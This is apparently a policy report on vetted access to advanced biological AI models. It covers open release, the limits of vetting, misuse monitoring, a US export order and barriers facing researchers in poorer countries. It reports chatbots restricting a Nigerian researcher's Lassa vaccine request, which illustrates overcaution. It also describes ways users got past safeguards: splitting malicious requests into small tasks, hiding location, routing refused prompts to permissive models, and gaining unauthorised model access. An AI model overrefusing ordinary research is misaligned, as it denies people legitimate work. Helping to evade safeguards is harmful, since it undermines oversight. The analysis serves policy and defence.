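The health systems show that scientists can work usefully under these conditions, but they were not built for large AI training runs. An environment for biological models would need a lot of secure computing power, which small laboratories could not afford. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends that the US Congress pay for a shared platform, with user fees to help keep it running. Without that subsidy, the rule would favour the best-funded laboratories even if it treated every applicant alike.

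### The case for keeping models open

Scientists who favour open release do so partly for practical reasons. To check a published result, other researchers need to run the model that produced it, which they may be unable to do if the company hosting it changes it or shuts it down. Brixi and colleagues published Evo 2's weights, code and training data partly so that others could examine and reproduce their work. DeepMind's policy of sending weights to academics meets some of this need, but it excludes scientists at companies and anyone whose application DeepMind rejects.

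Open models also let researchers adapt a tool for purposes its developer never considered. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey, 253 are adaptations of existing ones, and 58 of those build on ESM-2, a family of open protein models. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, describes one group that adapted the model to study how DNA folds inside cells and discusses uses in livestock breeding. Some of these groups might not have pursued their work if they had needed permission.

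Downloadable models also make scientists less dependent on foreign providers, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer or its developer's government decides. The United States and China produce most of the models in Epoch AI's survey, so if developers normally hosted their models instead of releasing them, scientists in most other countries would depend on an organisation abroad that could refuse them or cut them off. GPT-Rosalind, for example, was available only in the United States for its first five months. Trump and colleagues, who support temporary restrictions, warn that a pause limited to a few companies and national partners would start to resemble a scientific hierarchy, and that developers could use it to keep out competitors.

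The usual reply is that nearly everything can stay open. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and biosecurity* that only a narrow set of advanced biological models warrants oversight. They would begin with models trained on very large amounts of biological data using more than about 10²⁶ computing operations, and with models trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. The first criterion is very narrow, since even Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, used about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a 44th of the threshold. In practice, almost all the models overseen would be those that meet the second criterion, which is another reason to focus on data.

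This reply works well for most of biology. The adaptations of Evo 2 for DNA folding and livestock would have gone ahead under the BDL proposal, because neither needs restricted data. Evo 2 also shows that a model can leave out dangerous viruses, be otherwise fully open, and still be useful to many people.

The reply is less convincing for virologists, since the narrow slice of data it describes is their whole subject. BDL-1 is also broader than the reply implies. It covers viruses that infect plants as well as animals, so a crop scientist who sequenced a new cassava virus would have to put the data behind managed access, even though the virus poses no direct danger to people. The controls are fairly light, but they would still burden a laboratory that now uploads its sequences to a public database. A narrower BDL-1 would lose little security, given how many viral sequences are already public.

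Biologists are unlikely to agree on where the line should be. Rosetta Commons, a community of protein-design researchers, told the US standards agency in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2025) to expect no consensus on the best way to reduce the risks. Even if biologists agreed, rules would come too late for the eight red-rated tools that are already fully open. Safeguards against misuse of those tools have to come later in the process, for example when someone orders the DNA needed to make a designed molecule.

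## Does vetting stop the people it is meant to stop?

Vetting is probably good at stopping people who have little training and no institution behind them. It is much weaker against people with real credentials, such as a rogue scientist at a respected laboratory or a researcher in a government weapons program. Direct evidence is scarce because the access programs are new and a successful attacker would try not to be noticed. The most useful evidence comes from older crimes involving dangerous bacteria and from misuse that Anthropic has found among its ordinary users.

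### The unskilled individual

An unskilled attacker wants a model to supply knowledge they lack. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers of this kind the most immediate misuse risk. The default safeguards are the main protection here, and vetting only has to avoid exempting the attacker from them. Checking affiliation should usually be enough, since someone with no scientific job can't easily persuade a university or company to vouch for them. Checking identity alone would achieve little, because the attacker's passport is genuine and they may have no criminal record. A written statement of purpose is also weak evidence, since any chatbot can now draft a convincing one.

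Someone vetting is meant to stop may have the best chance of getting in by using another person's access. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they got in partly because one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. They did not need to deceive a vetting process, and they had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Every approved organisation and supplier adds people who could share their access, so unauthorised access may become more likely as a program grows, even if it checks each new applicant carefully.

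An untrained person who got around vetting would still have to do the laboratory work, and the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues got little help from AI with that work.

### The trained lone actor

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* analyses "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. Someone with a biology degree is better able to attempt this than a novice, and would probably benefit more from using a model.

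If this person has left science, a check on current affiliation should catch them, unless it relies on an old university email address. They would still pass a check on their scientific record, because their publications are real. A program that accepts publications in place of an employer is fairer to independent researchers, but also easier for this attacker to enter. The most useful check would be to require a specific project and ask a colleague or funder to confirm it. The attacker could respond by registering a small company, where they would also be the person responsible for preventing misuse.

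In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, used a fraudulent order to buy plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection, a supplier of microorganisms. The supplier's checks did not stop the shipment, but one of its telephone operators alerted the authorities, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*. Police seized the freeze-dried bacteria before anyone had revived them. Harris said he had ordered them as research for a book. He received 18 months' probation for wire fraud, according to The Washington Post's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*. The case led Congress to pass new legislation, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* recounts.

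Similarly alert staff could help an AI developer, but unlike the police, the developer could not get back what it had already supplied.

### The insider at a respectable institution

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several media organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The US Department of Justice concluded in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had acted alone in sending them. Investigators had traced the spores to a flask, labelled RMR-1029, that Ivins had created and maintained. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the case.

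The FBI asked a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the science. In 2011 the committee found that the link between the spores and the flask, RMR-1029, was weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask but did not prove it, partly because some of the shared mutations could have arisen independently. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the anthrax's origin, and it took no view on anyone's guilt. The Justice Department replied that the FBI had always relied on the whole investigation, including ordinary police work.

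If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed nearly every check that AI developers now use. Ivins had a verifiable identity, a job at a government laboratory and an official reason to work with anthrax. A more intrusive check might have worked. The Associated Press (2011) reported that a court-ordered panel of behavioural experts found that Ivins's psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance, and therefore from access to anthrax, had officials known about it. According to Good Morning America, the panel also found that officials could have consulted the medical records containing this information.

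AI developers should not require applicants' medical records. Attackers are so rare that a rule excluding people with a history of mental illness would reject a huge number of harmless scientists for each attacker it stopped and discourage others from seeking treatment.

The investigation also shows how easily an expert can look guilty. Steven Hatfill, an earlier suspect, had worked at the same institute, seemed to know how to spread anthrax by post, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. He had an infection at the time that could also explain the antibiotic. Investigators eventually ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. Reviewers who monitor AI use will see similar coincidences, since people who study a pathogen ask about its dangers as part of their job.

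The anthrax letters differ from AI misuse in one important way, because anyone with Ivins's materials and experience would have had little need for a chatbot. Controls on the spores would have mattered more, and these were poor. PBS reported that Army auditors found the pathogens lacked the minimum protection that nuclear and chemical weapons received, and that contractor laboratories did not screen the people who handled the pathogens.

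Vetted access matters more for insiders who want to work outside their speciality, because they have more to learn from a model and their questions are more likely to stand out from their approved project.

### State programs and Anthropic's five cases

A state can give its scientists real laboratories, grants and job titles, so it doesn't have to forge the evidence that vetting relies on. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could have supported a biological weapons program. The researchers used ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved. None of them had gone through a trusted-access program, so the cases are evidence about classifiers and location blocks more than about vetting.

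| Research | What raised suspicion | Institution or government link | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Civilian researchers planned the work at a military institute and used a platform that concealed their location | Military research institute | Blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped to edit related research documents |
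| Adapting avian influenza to mammals | The virus could have gained pandemic potential, and the researcher concealed their location and identity | Credible research institution | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | The work involved live viruses, and the account was a covert relay serving more than a dozen customers | State-associated disease laboratory | Let Opus 5 draft a full grant application in about an hour |
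| Designing molecules from animal venoms, with painkillers as a stated goal | Some of the toxins are under export control because they could incapacitate people | State-supported research program | Mostly allowed the work |
| Redesigning toxins, largely for medical purposes | The researcher told Claude to keep the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports | National public research program | Mostly allowed the work |

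Anthropic never established that any of this research was for weapons. It described the people involved as working scientists and did not accuse them of intending harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its judgment. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that in every case Anthropic suspected a link to a government or military in a banned country, deliberate concealment, or both.

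Some of those suspicions are more serious than others. Gain-of-function work at a military institute is a good reason to investigate. State funding is much weaker evidence, because governments pay for a lot of ordinary biology. The vague progress reports could come from a secret program or from a scientist protecting unpublished work.

Experts who saw the report before publication disagreed with Anthropic about how much it proved. In Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, former US defence official Andrew Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more cautious about the chikungunya case: "What we don’t know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein's description fits the published evidence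 better.

Researchers may not know that their work serves a weapons program. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of scientists. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research because their superiors had not told them the program's aim. A scientist in that position could answer every question about purpose honestly and pass vetting. A developer would need intelligence about the institution to detect such a program, and governments are more likely to have it.

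#### What the cases imply for location checks

Anthropic blocks users in certain countries, but in these cases the blocks failed. After Anthropic banned the accounts connected with the chikungunya platform in May, the operator returned within days. The Frontier Model Forum had warned in 2025 that users can disguise their location and that sanctions lists don't match actual threats very well.

A disguised location is also poor evidence of bad intentions. An honest scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude, just as a weapons scientist does. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts and judged most of them to be ordinary civilian science. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, overstates this finding by describing all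 35 as potentially concerning.

Location checks make access slower and less reliable for a state program. But a developer can't use them to tell which of the people hiding their location are dangerous, and the checks don't stop an attacker in an approved country.

A more serious breach may have occurred in June. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relayed an anonymous claim that the US had restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If the suspicion was correct, a state-linked group got into a model meant only for vetted users. Anthropic's September report includes no cases of biological misuse of Mythos.

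Anthropic concludes from the five cases that trusted-access programs are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities. The cases support its claim that classifiers are not enough. In the venom and toxin cases, the classifier mostly allowed the work because its designers had aimed it at novices seeking known weapons, and the researchers were experts studying new compounds. But the cases don't show that vetting would have done better. The users were scientists with real projects and, as far as Anthropic could tell, real institutions, so many of them could probably have passed the checks on identity, affiliation and purpose if they had worked in a supported country.

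### Watching what approved users do

Monitoring gives an AI company another chance to catch someone it should not have approved. It is particularly useful when a harmful project consists of requests that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic saw this with an Iranian malware developer. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the malware developer split the job into smaller tasks.

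A series of slightly suspicious requests can be informative even when each one reveals little. Suppose a user sends 50 requests, each of which an attacker would be 10% more likely to send than an honest researcher. If the requests are independent, together they multiply the odds that the user is an attacker by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. With one attacker among 100,000 users, the odds would rise to roughly 1 in 850. That could justify a closer look at the account, but not a ban. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because requests from the same project are not independent, and an honest scientist with an unusual project will send many unusual requests.

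A developer can only link requests that it can see and has kept. The chikungunya platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic could see only part of the activity. Monitoring would work better if developers shared warnings about serious cases, as Anthropic says it did here, though each warning also spreads information about people who may be innocent.

Storing users' requests is a problem for confidential research. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5, and its biology verification program keeps data for the same period. Many companies in regulated industries found this difficult to accept because rules limit who may see material such as drug-safety reports. They had been relying on zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. But the chikungunya platform also used a zero-retention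 service to hide what its customers were asking.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a possible compromise. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of activity for signs of stolen login details or serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities. It sends any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the records.

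More than 100 customers, large banks in particular, helped design the system. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the head of a banking-security group said that eight of its members had helped decide who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the records. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

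The arrangement suits a drug company worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password. The company gets the warning, knows what the employee is supposed to be working on, and can investigate without showing its research to outsiders. It also has a strong interest in stopping misuse.

Sending warnings to the customer would work badly if the customer were the threat. A front company or a state laboratory would receive warnings about its own activity and could ignore them or learn what to avoid. The system therefore depends on the developer having vetted the institution well. For the riskiest biology, a safer version would send at least the most serious warnings to someone outside the customer's organisation, perhaps with the scientific details withheld until there was good reason to look further.

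Anthropic's announcement also leaves unclear whether the software can compare activity across customers. If it can't, someone could divide a project between two organisations and neither would see a pattern.

### Does vetting only burden the honest?

Critics of vetting can argue that honest researchers will go through it while determined attackers use something else. The chikungunya platform is good evidence for this. Its operator built a service that sent biology requests to more permissive models, and tested that requests Claude would normally reject never reached it. Open-weight models are an even simpler alternative because nobody can withdraw them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that safeguards on one company's models may become obsolete once other developers release equally capable models without them.

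The main reply is that the alternatives are often worse. The avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude but, by Anthropic's estimate, received mostly clerical help, because the safeguards had restricted the work to weaker models. Switching services also takes time and money, which a lone attacker has less of than a state.

This reply holds only while the restricted model is substantially better than models anyone can use. Before restricting a subject, developers could test this by having experts compare their model's answers with those of the best open models. If an open model's answers were equally useful, the restriction would inconvenience honest researchers and barely slow an attacker. Developers would need to repeat the comparison as open models improved, and they should be willing to lift restrictions that no longer hinder attackers.

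Vetting also creates a record of each approved user's real name and employer, which gives investigators a place to start if something goes wrong. This should deter a scientist with a career to lose. It does little to deter people using disposable accounts, as the chikungunya operator's quick return shows, or a state program that doesn't expect its own police to investigate. The record also ends if the user switches to a model running on their own computer.

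DNA suppliers may still stop an attacker who gets all their advice from an open model. But CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that, over time, comparing orders with lists of known hazards will probably fail to detect AI-designed agents.

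## Which researchers in poorer countries are shut out, and by what?

Researchers in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs, as the World Bank classifies them) can lose access to restricted biological capabilities by rule or by cost. A rule excludes them when a program doesn't accept their country, nationality or kind of institution, regardless of any evidence about them. Cost excludes them when they may apply but lack the money, staff or legal help to meet the conditions. A developer can remove the first barrier by changing its rules, if its government agrees. Removing the second usually requires someone to pay or the developer to accept a cheaper form of proof.

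Researchers faced both kinds of exclusion in December 2026. Access to Anthropic's Mythos models was confirmed only for organisations in the United States, which is exclusion by rule. OpenAI had accepted applications for GPT-Rosalind from eligible organisations worldwide since September, so the burden of qualifying now matters more for that model than exclusion by rule.

### One request for help with a Lassa vaccine

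Lassa fever is a viral disease that circulates in West Africa. After a recent resurgence, Nigeria's federal government called on researchers to develop vaccines against it. One Nigerian researcher, whose laboratory designs vaccines using bacteriophages, decided to respond and in 2026 described what happened.

The researcher planned to use reverse vaccinology, which starts from a pathogen's genome instead of the live pathogen. Software predicts which small pieces of the virus (epitopes) the immune system is likely to recognise, and scientists then test those pieces as a vaccine in the laboratory. Lassa strains differ, so the researcher first needed to choose sequences that represented the strains circulating in Nigeria. The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for guidance on this and later steps.

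The researcher reports that ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their answers. DeepSeek answered the scientific question in much more detail and then helped design the epitopes. The laboratory was then ready to attach them to the surface of a bacteriophage and test the result as a vaccine. The researcher supports biological safeguards in general, but asks what one company's refusal achieves when another company's model gives the answer.

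This is one person's recollection, without the exact prompts or model versions. ChatGPT and Claude gave some help, and different wording might have got more from them. Nobody has yet shown that DeepSeek's epitopes work, so it may have complied more readily without giving a better answer. The account fits BioTIER's results, in which a DeepSeek model answered nearly all of the questions that models were supposed to refuse.

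It is also unclear whether the researcher's nationality made any difference. The same classifier would probably have blocked a scientist in Boston who sent the same words. However, the Boston scientist might work at an organisation that could get the block lifted, and is less likely to need help with Lassa. Even if a rule restricting questions about dangerous viruses applies to everyone, it most affects the places where those viruses make people ill.

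### Barred countries and late launches

Companies decide country by country where to sell their models, and some countries are always excluded. The clearest published example is in the rules of Anthropic's AI for Science program, which gives researchers free use of Claude but bars legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria, as well as Crimea and the Russian-backed "republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk. Most of the nine countries are low- or middle-income.

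The rule depends on where applicants live, not their nationality. A Sudanese virologist who has settled in Kenya can apply, but nobody living in Sudan can. The rule also doesn't closely follow changes in US foreign policy. The United States took Syria off its list of terrorism sponsors on 24 August 2026, but the version of the rules that Anthropic issued the next day still excludes people living in Syria. The company may have had other legal grounds, but a microbiologist in Damascus cannot contest the exclusion, because Anthropic's decisions are final.

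Some barred scientists use the models anyway by hiding their location. Most of them are probably harmless, since Anthropic searched activity linked to adversarial states and found mainly ordinary civilian science.

Working in a supported country does not guarantee access to restricted models. The technology site tbreak notes that Anthropic supports its chatbot and API in the United Arab Emirates, but that Mythos 5.1 was available more narrowly. The Emirates is a rich country, so this barrier has little to do with poverty.

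Launching a model first in the United States also excludes researchers elsewhere for a time. GPT-Rosalind was a US-only preview for nearly five months. Such a delay matters more because models improve quickly. Between June and November 2026, the public Fable model's score on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models as scientific agents, rose from 24.7% to 74.6%. By the time a model launches in other countries, US researchers may have moved on to a much better one.

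### The export order of June 2026

The broadest exclusion so far came from the US government. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also launched Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for organisations that already used its predecessor. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes these organisations as a small number of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

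On 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department barring it, under national security export controls, from giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the ban covered foreigners both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to Techzine, the company could not immediately verify who its users were, so it could not block only foreigners. Claude Opus 4.8 and the older models stayed available.

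The order gave no details of the security concern, but neither of the reported explanations involved biology. Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic replied that the method worked only in one narrow case and could get similar help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. An anonymous source later suggested that officials also suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos.

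*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Under US law, letting a foreigner use controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" even if nothing leaves the country. The firm therefore advised companies to find out which of their foreign staff could reach the models, including through internal software that called them automatically. A Kenyan researcher at a university in Texas would have come under the same ban as one in Nairobi, and the university would have had a legal reason to ask about nationality.

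Critics thought the order made little sense. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, noted that the same government wanted to export advanced AI chips to China. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product like a weapon in its press releases. That is harsh, but vetting users does carry this risk. A developer has to stress how dangerous a model is to justify the checks, and a government can then cite the same warnings to justify banning whole nationalities.

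On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would start restoring access the next day (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The ban had lasted 18 days.

Biologists in poorer countries lost very little during those days. Fable 5 had been public for only three days and blocked nearly all biology questions, and Mythos 5 had never been offered to them. But the episode showed how quickly a government can withdraw a model hosted in its territory, for reasons unrelated to its users' conduct. Even a laboratory that had passed every check on identity, purpose and biosafety would have lost access.

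The public regained access to Fable 5, but only approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. Most foreigners therefore still could not use Mythos, even though the legal ban on them had ended.

### Where could biologists use Mythos by December?

The United States is the only country confirmed to have organisations with access. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, and the model was available only to "a set of US organizations". The company was working with the US government to add partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. It had also developed the program in partnership with the government, so a laboratory in Ghana may need approval from both Anthropic and the US government, and only Anthropic has an application form.

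Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. According to the model's product page, vetted organisations can use it. The page no longer specifies American ones, but it names no countries. Some foreign laboratories may therefore have had access by December without any public sign of it. Anthropic's sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, offers to notify organisations that may be eligible but does not specify where they have to be.

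Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme, Project Glasswing, gave defenders of important software access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. This shows that the company can vet foreign organisations when it and the US government want it to, but not that any of them could use the model for biology.

When Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had designed proteins that bind tightly to a surface protein of the Nipah virus, scientists in Bangladesh and India could not use the model, although most Nipah outbreaks in recent decades have been in those two countries. The Nipah protein was one of 12 targets Anthropic gave the model. On Nipah and two other targets, the designs bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in competitions run by the company Adaptyv Bio, though one competitor, working on a different part of the Nipah protein,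 did about as well. A tightly binding protein can be a first step towards a treatment.

Much of what these researchers are missing may be due to safeguards rather than to lack of access to Mythos. On another protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. The public version of Opus 5.5 has classifiers on biology. Anthropic could offer verified scientists abroad an Opus model with lighter biology safeguards, much as it already offers security teams Opus 5.5 with advanced cyber abilities. The scientists would still need vetting, because such a model would carry some of the same dangers, but Anthropic could offer it before deciding who may use Mythos.

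### Business accounts and prices

Some barriers come from treating access as a product for business customers. Only existing customers can apply to OpenAI's special access program, though a university in Uganda could still apply for Trusted Access through the public form.

Price is a more ordinary obstacle. At Mythos 5.2's list prices, an analysis using 500 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens would cost $6,000 before any discount for repeated text. A drug company could easily pay that, but a group that depends on small grants might have to choose between the analysis and a year's supplies.

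An American laboratory with little money faces the same price as one in a poorer country, so price alone would not explain who is excluded. But poorer countries have more laboratories with little money, and these must often pay in a foreign currency. Grants or discounts could remove these cost barriers without changing any safety rule.

### Biosafety committees, security staff and indemnities

The requirements that protect against misuse are harder to waive. OpenAI's Trusted Access contract requires insider-risk controls and an unlimited indemnity, and the "Know Your Scientist" proposal favours institutions with a biosafety committee.

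The available data on biosafety describe countries, while these requirements apply to institutions. In the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluations, outside experts and a country's own officials score its readiness for health emergencies. Two of the scores, each from 1 to 5, concern biosafety and biosecurity. One covers the government's oversight system for facilities that handle dangerous pathogens, and the other covers training and practice. A university can have an excellent committee even if its country scores poorly on both, and many laboratories in a country with a good score can have no committee at all.

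The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which NTI helped to produce, has the same limitation and is now five years old. It found that 94% of the 195 countries it covered had no national oversight of dual-use research. Only about a dozen had it, so most rich countries lacked it too. An AI developer that required such oversight would exclude most of the world's biologists, in rich and poor countries alike. Approval by a committee at the applicant's own institution is a more realistic requirement, but neither assessment counts how many laboratories could meet it.

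An applicant has to meet every requirement at once, so even good figures on biosafety committees would not show how many laboratories qualify. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of the laboratories in a country have a biosafety committee, 50% can name someone to monitor insider threats, and 40% have a legal office willing to accept the indemnity. If the three were unrelated, 12% of laboratories would qualify. If the same well-run laboratories had all three, the share could be as high as 40%. A survey would need to ask each laboratory about all the requirements.

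Some of these requirements are easier to meet than they look, since a small institute could appoint an existing staff member to oversee access, and several institutes could share a biosafety officer. The indemnity is harder because a university cannot limit what it might owe. OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause, which may help the many public universities and state laboratories in poorer countries. However, they would first have to show OpenAI that the exemption applies under their own law, and private research institutes would not qualify.

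These barriers exclude laboratories by cost rather than by country, though the effect on a rejected laboratory may be the same. A rule that requires a safety committee will exclude more laboratories where governments and universities have never paid for one, even though it doesn't name any country. A grant to set up a committee would do more good than a discount on tokens, since the committee would also make the laboratory's physical work safer.

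### Identity documents and unfamiliar universities

Most working scientists have a passport or national identity card, but the checking service may not recognise it, or the name on it may not match the spelling on their publications. Some applicants may also be uneasy about the amount of personal information required. After the June shutdown, Anthropic said it might require identity checks for Claude. Techzine reported that, depending on the method, the company could keep a scan of a government document, a photograph or video of the user, and measurements of the user's face.

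A nationality rule makes such documents far more important. A developer checking only whether someone is a real scientist can rely on colleagues, publications or a university address. If a government bars foreigners, the developer needs proof of citizenship from everybody, including those entitled to access.

Institutions can be harder to verify than individuals. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, which describes free and discounted subscriptions, says that most applications take five to seven business days to review. Applicants confirm their affiliation and briefly describe their research. Their university must be accredited, so reviewers need to know which national bodies can accredit one. Accreditation is easy to check for a large American university but harder for a new one in Malawi with an unreliable website. A regional adviser or a list of recognised accreditors would help.

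When a reviewer can't confirm something, the applicant has to supply more evidence or accept a refusal. A small group whose records are hard to check can suffer most of the false rejections. No one knows how often this happens to researchers in low- and middle-income countries.

Disputing a decision can also be expensive. Under the AI for Science rules, all disputes must be heard in San Francisco, and Anthropic's liability is capped at $1,000 or the value of the credits, whichever is less. Successful applicants may lose their award if they don't reply to an email within five business days, and they may have to return signed legal papers within 14 days. Those deadlines are reasonable for someone with a steady internet connection and a responsive university lawyer, but harder to meet without them.

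### Free seats and research credits

Anthropic has done more about price than about the other barriers. In August it offered scientists 10,000 subsidised Claude subscriptions. Standard seats, normally $20 a month, are free, and premium seats, normally $100, cost $15. The plan also includes a small monthly allowance for running Claude through the API, capped at $500 per research group.

The senior scientist who leads a laboratory has to apply and can then add colleagues, up to 25 seats in all. This is a sensible way to include students, who would have trouble proving their credentials alone. But if every laboratory filled all its seats, the initial offer would reach only 400 laboratories worldwide.

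The legal terms in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) require a laboratory to be in a region where the plan is available and to have a valid payment method even if every seat is free. A researcher whose bank card doesn't work abroad could therefore be denied free seats. After 12 months the plan renews at the price at that time unless the laboratory cancels. At today's standard price, 25 seats would cost $6,000 a year.

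Companies are not eligible, which excludes private vaccine manufacturers in countries such as India. Government disease-control laboratories may not be eligible either, since the offer is for accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes. Excluding these laboratories would be strange, because they often do the first work on an outbreak.

Larger projects can each apply for up to $50,000 in credits from Anthropic's AI for Science program. Anthropic says any researcher can apply, though its rules exclude residents of the barred countries. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (October 2026) reports that the program had supported hundreds of projects and was working with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups from around the world.

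None of this gives biologists the restricted capabilities. Anthropic said in August that researchers in biology and chemistry would "still be limited to our Opus-class models" for now.

| Offer | Who can get it | Price to the laboratory | Does it unlock restricted biology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard seat for scientists | Verified university and nonprofit research groups in supported regions | Free for 12 months | No |
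| Premium seat for scientists | The same groups | $15 a month for 12 months | No |
| AI for Science credits | Researchers outside the barred countries, if selected | Free use worth up to $50,000 per project | No |
| Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted organisations, with only US ones confirmed | $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written | Yes |

Anthropic does give each application for credits a biosecurity assessment, to see whether the project might speed up harmful work. A foreign virologist could pass it, and Anthropic would then know the person's name, institution and project, which is much of what it would need to decide on access to Mythos. If successful applicants could carry the result over to the verification program, they would not have to apply twice, though Anthropic would still have to check their laboratory's security and satisfy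 the US government.

The subsidies are also small compared with Anthropic's support for American science. At list prices, 10,000 free standard seats are worth $2.4 million a year. If all 10,000 scientists chose premium seats, the discount would be worth $10.2 million. In October, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*, the company committed $150 million over three years, an average of $50 million a year, to the Genesis Mission, a US federal program for AI in science. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the research credits and because American scientists can also claim the worldwide seats.

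A free seat is still useful, because Opus models can explain papers, write analysis code and help with plenty of biology. In Upstream, Seun Olufemi describes a survey of 212 people in Bioinformatics Outreach Nigeria, a community that teaches the use of computers in biology. Half called research in the field very difficult, and another 33.5% somewhat difficult. When asked about their main problem with bioinformatics tools, 24.5% named a lack of training or knowledge and 23.1% a lack of resources or equipment.

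Olufemi argues that AI could act as a personal tutor where mentors are scarce. Most of that tutoring would not involve dangerous biology, so ordinary Claude could provide it. Power cuts and slow connections would make both it and Mythos less useful. The survey covered members of one community and did not ask about vetted access, but it suggests that many Nigerian researchers have more pressing problems than biology classifiers. For the smaller number who work on viruses such as Lassa, the free seat would not solve the problem they face.

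### Who applies, and from where?

Neither OpenAI's program documents nor Anthropic's announcements of its seats and verification program break down applicants or approved users by country. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the exclusion comes from rules, costs or reviewers' mistakes.

Approvals alone would not reveal which researchers are shut out, or why. If a program had approved two African laboratories, it might have rejected 50 others, or only two might have applied. Many rejections would point to the program's criteria or its reviewers. Few applications might mean that laboratories had read the indemnity clause and given up, or that they had never heard of the program.

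A developer could publish the number of applications started, completed, approved and refused in each country, with the main reasons for refusal. If a country had very few applicants, the developer could group it with others in its region to avoid identifying anyone. These figures would still leave out laboratories that never applied. To learn about them, someone would have to ask scientists directly, perhaps by adding questions about AI access to surveys like the one in Nigeria.

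## Is unequal access justified?

An engineered pandemic could reach every country, so a laboratory in Malawi that can't use Mythos still benefits if restricting the model prevents one. But if the laboratory's scientists lose months of work on a local disease, the harm falls mostly on people nearby. Whether this is fair depends partly on the size of the pandemic risk and of the harm from lost research, and partly on what countries owe one another.

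### The case for restriction

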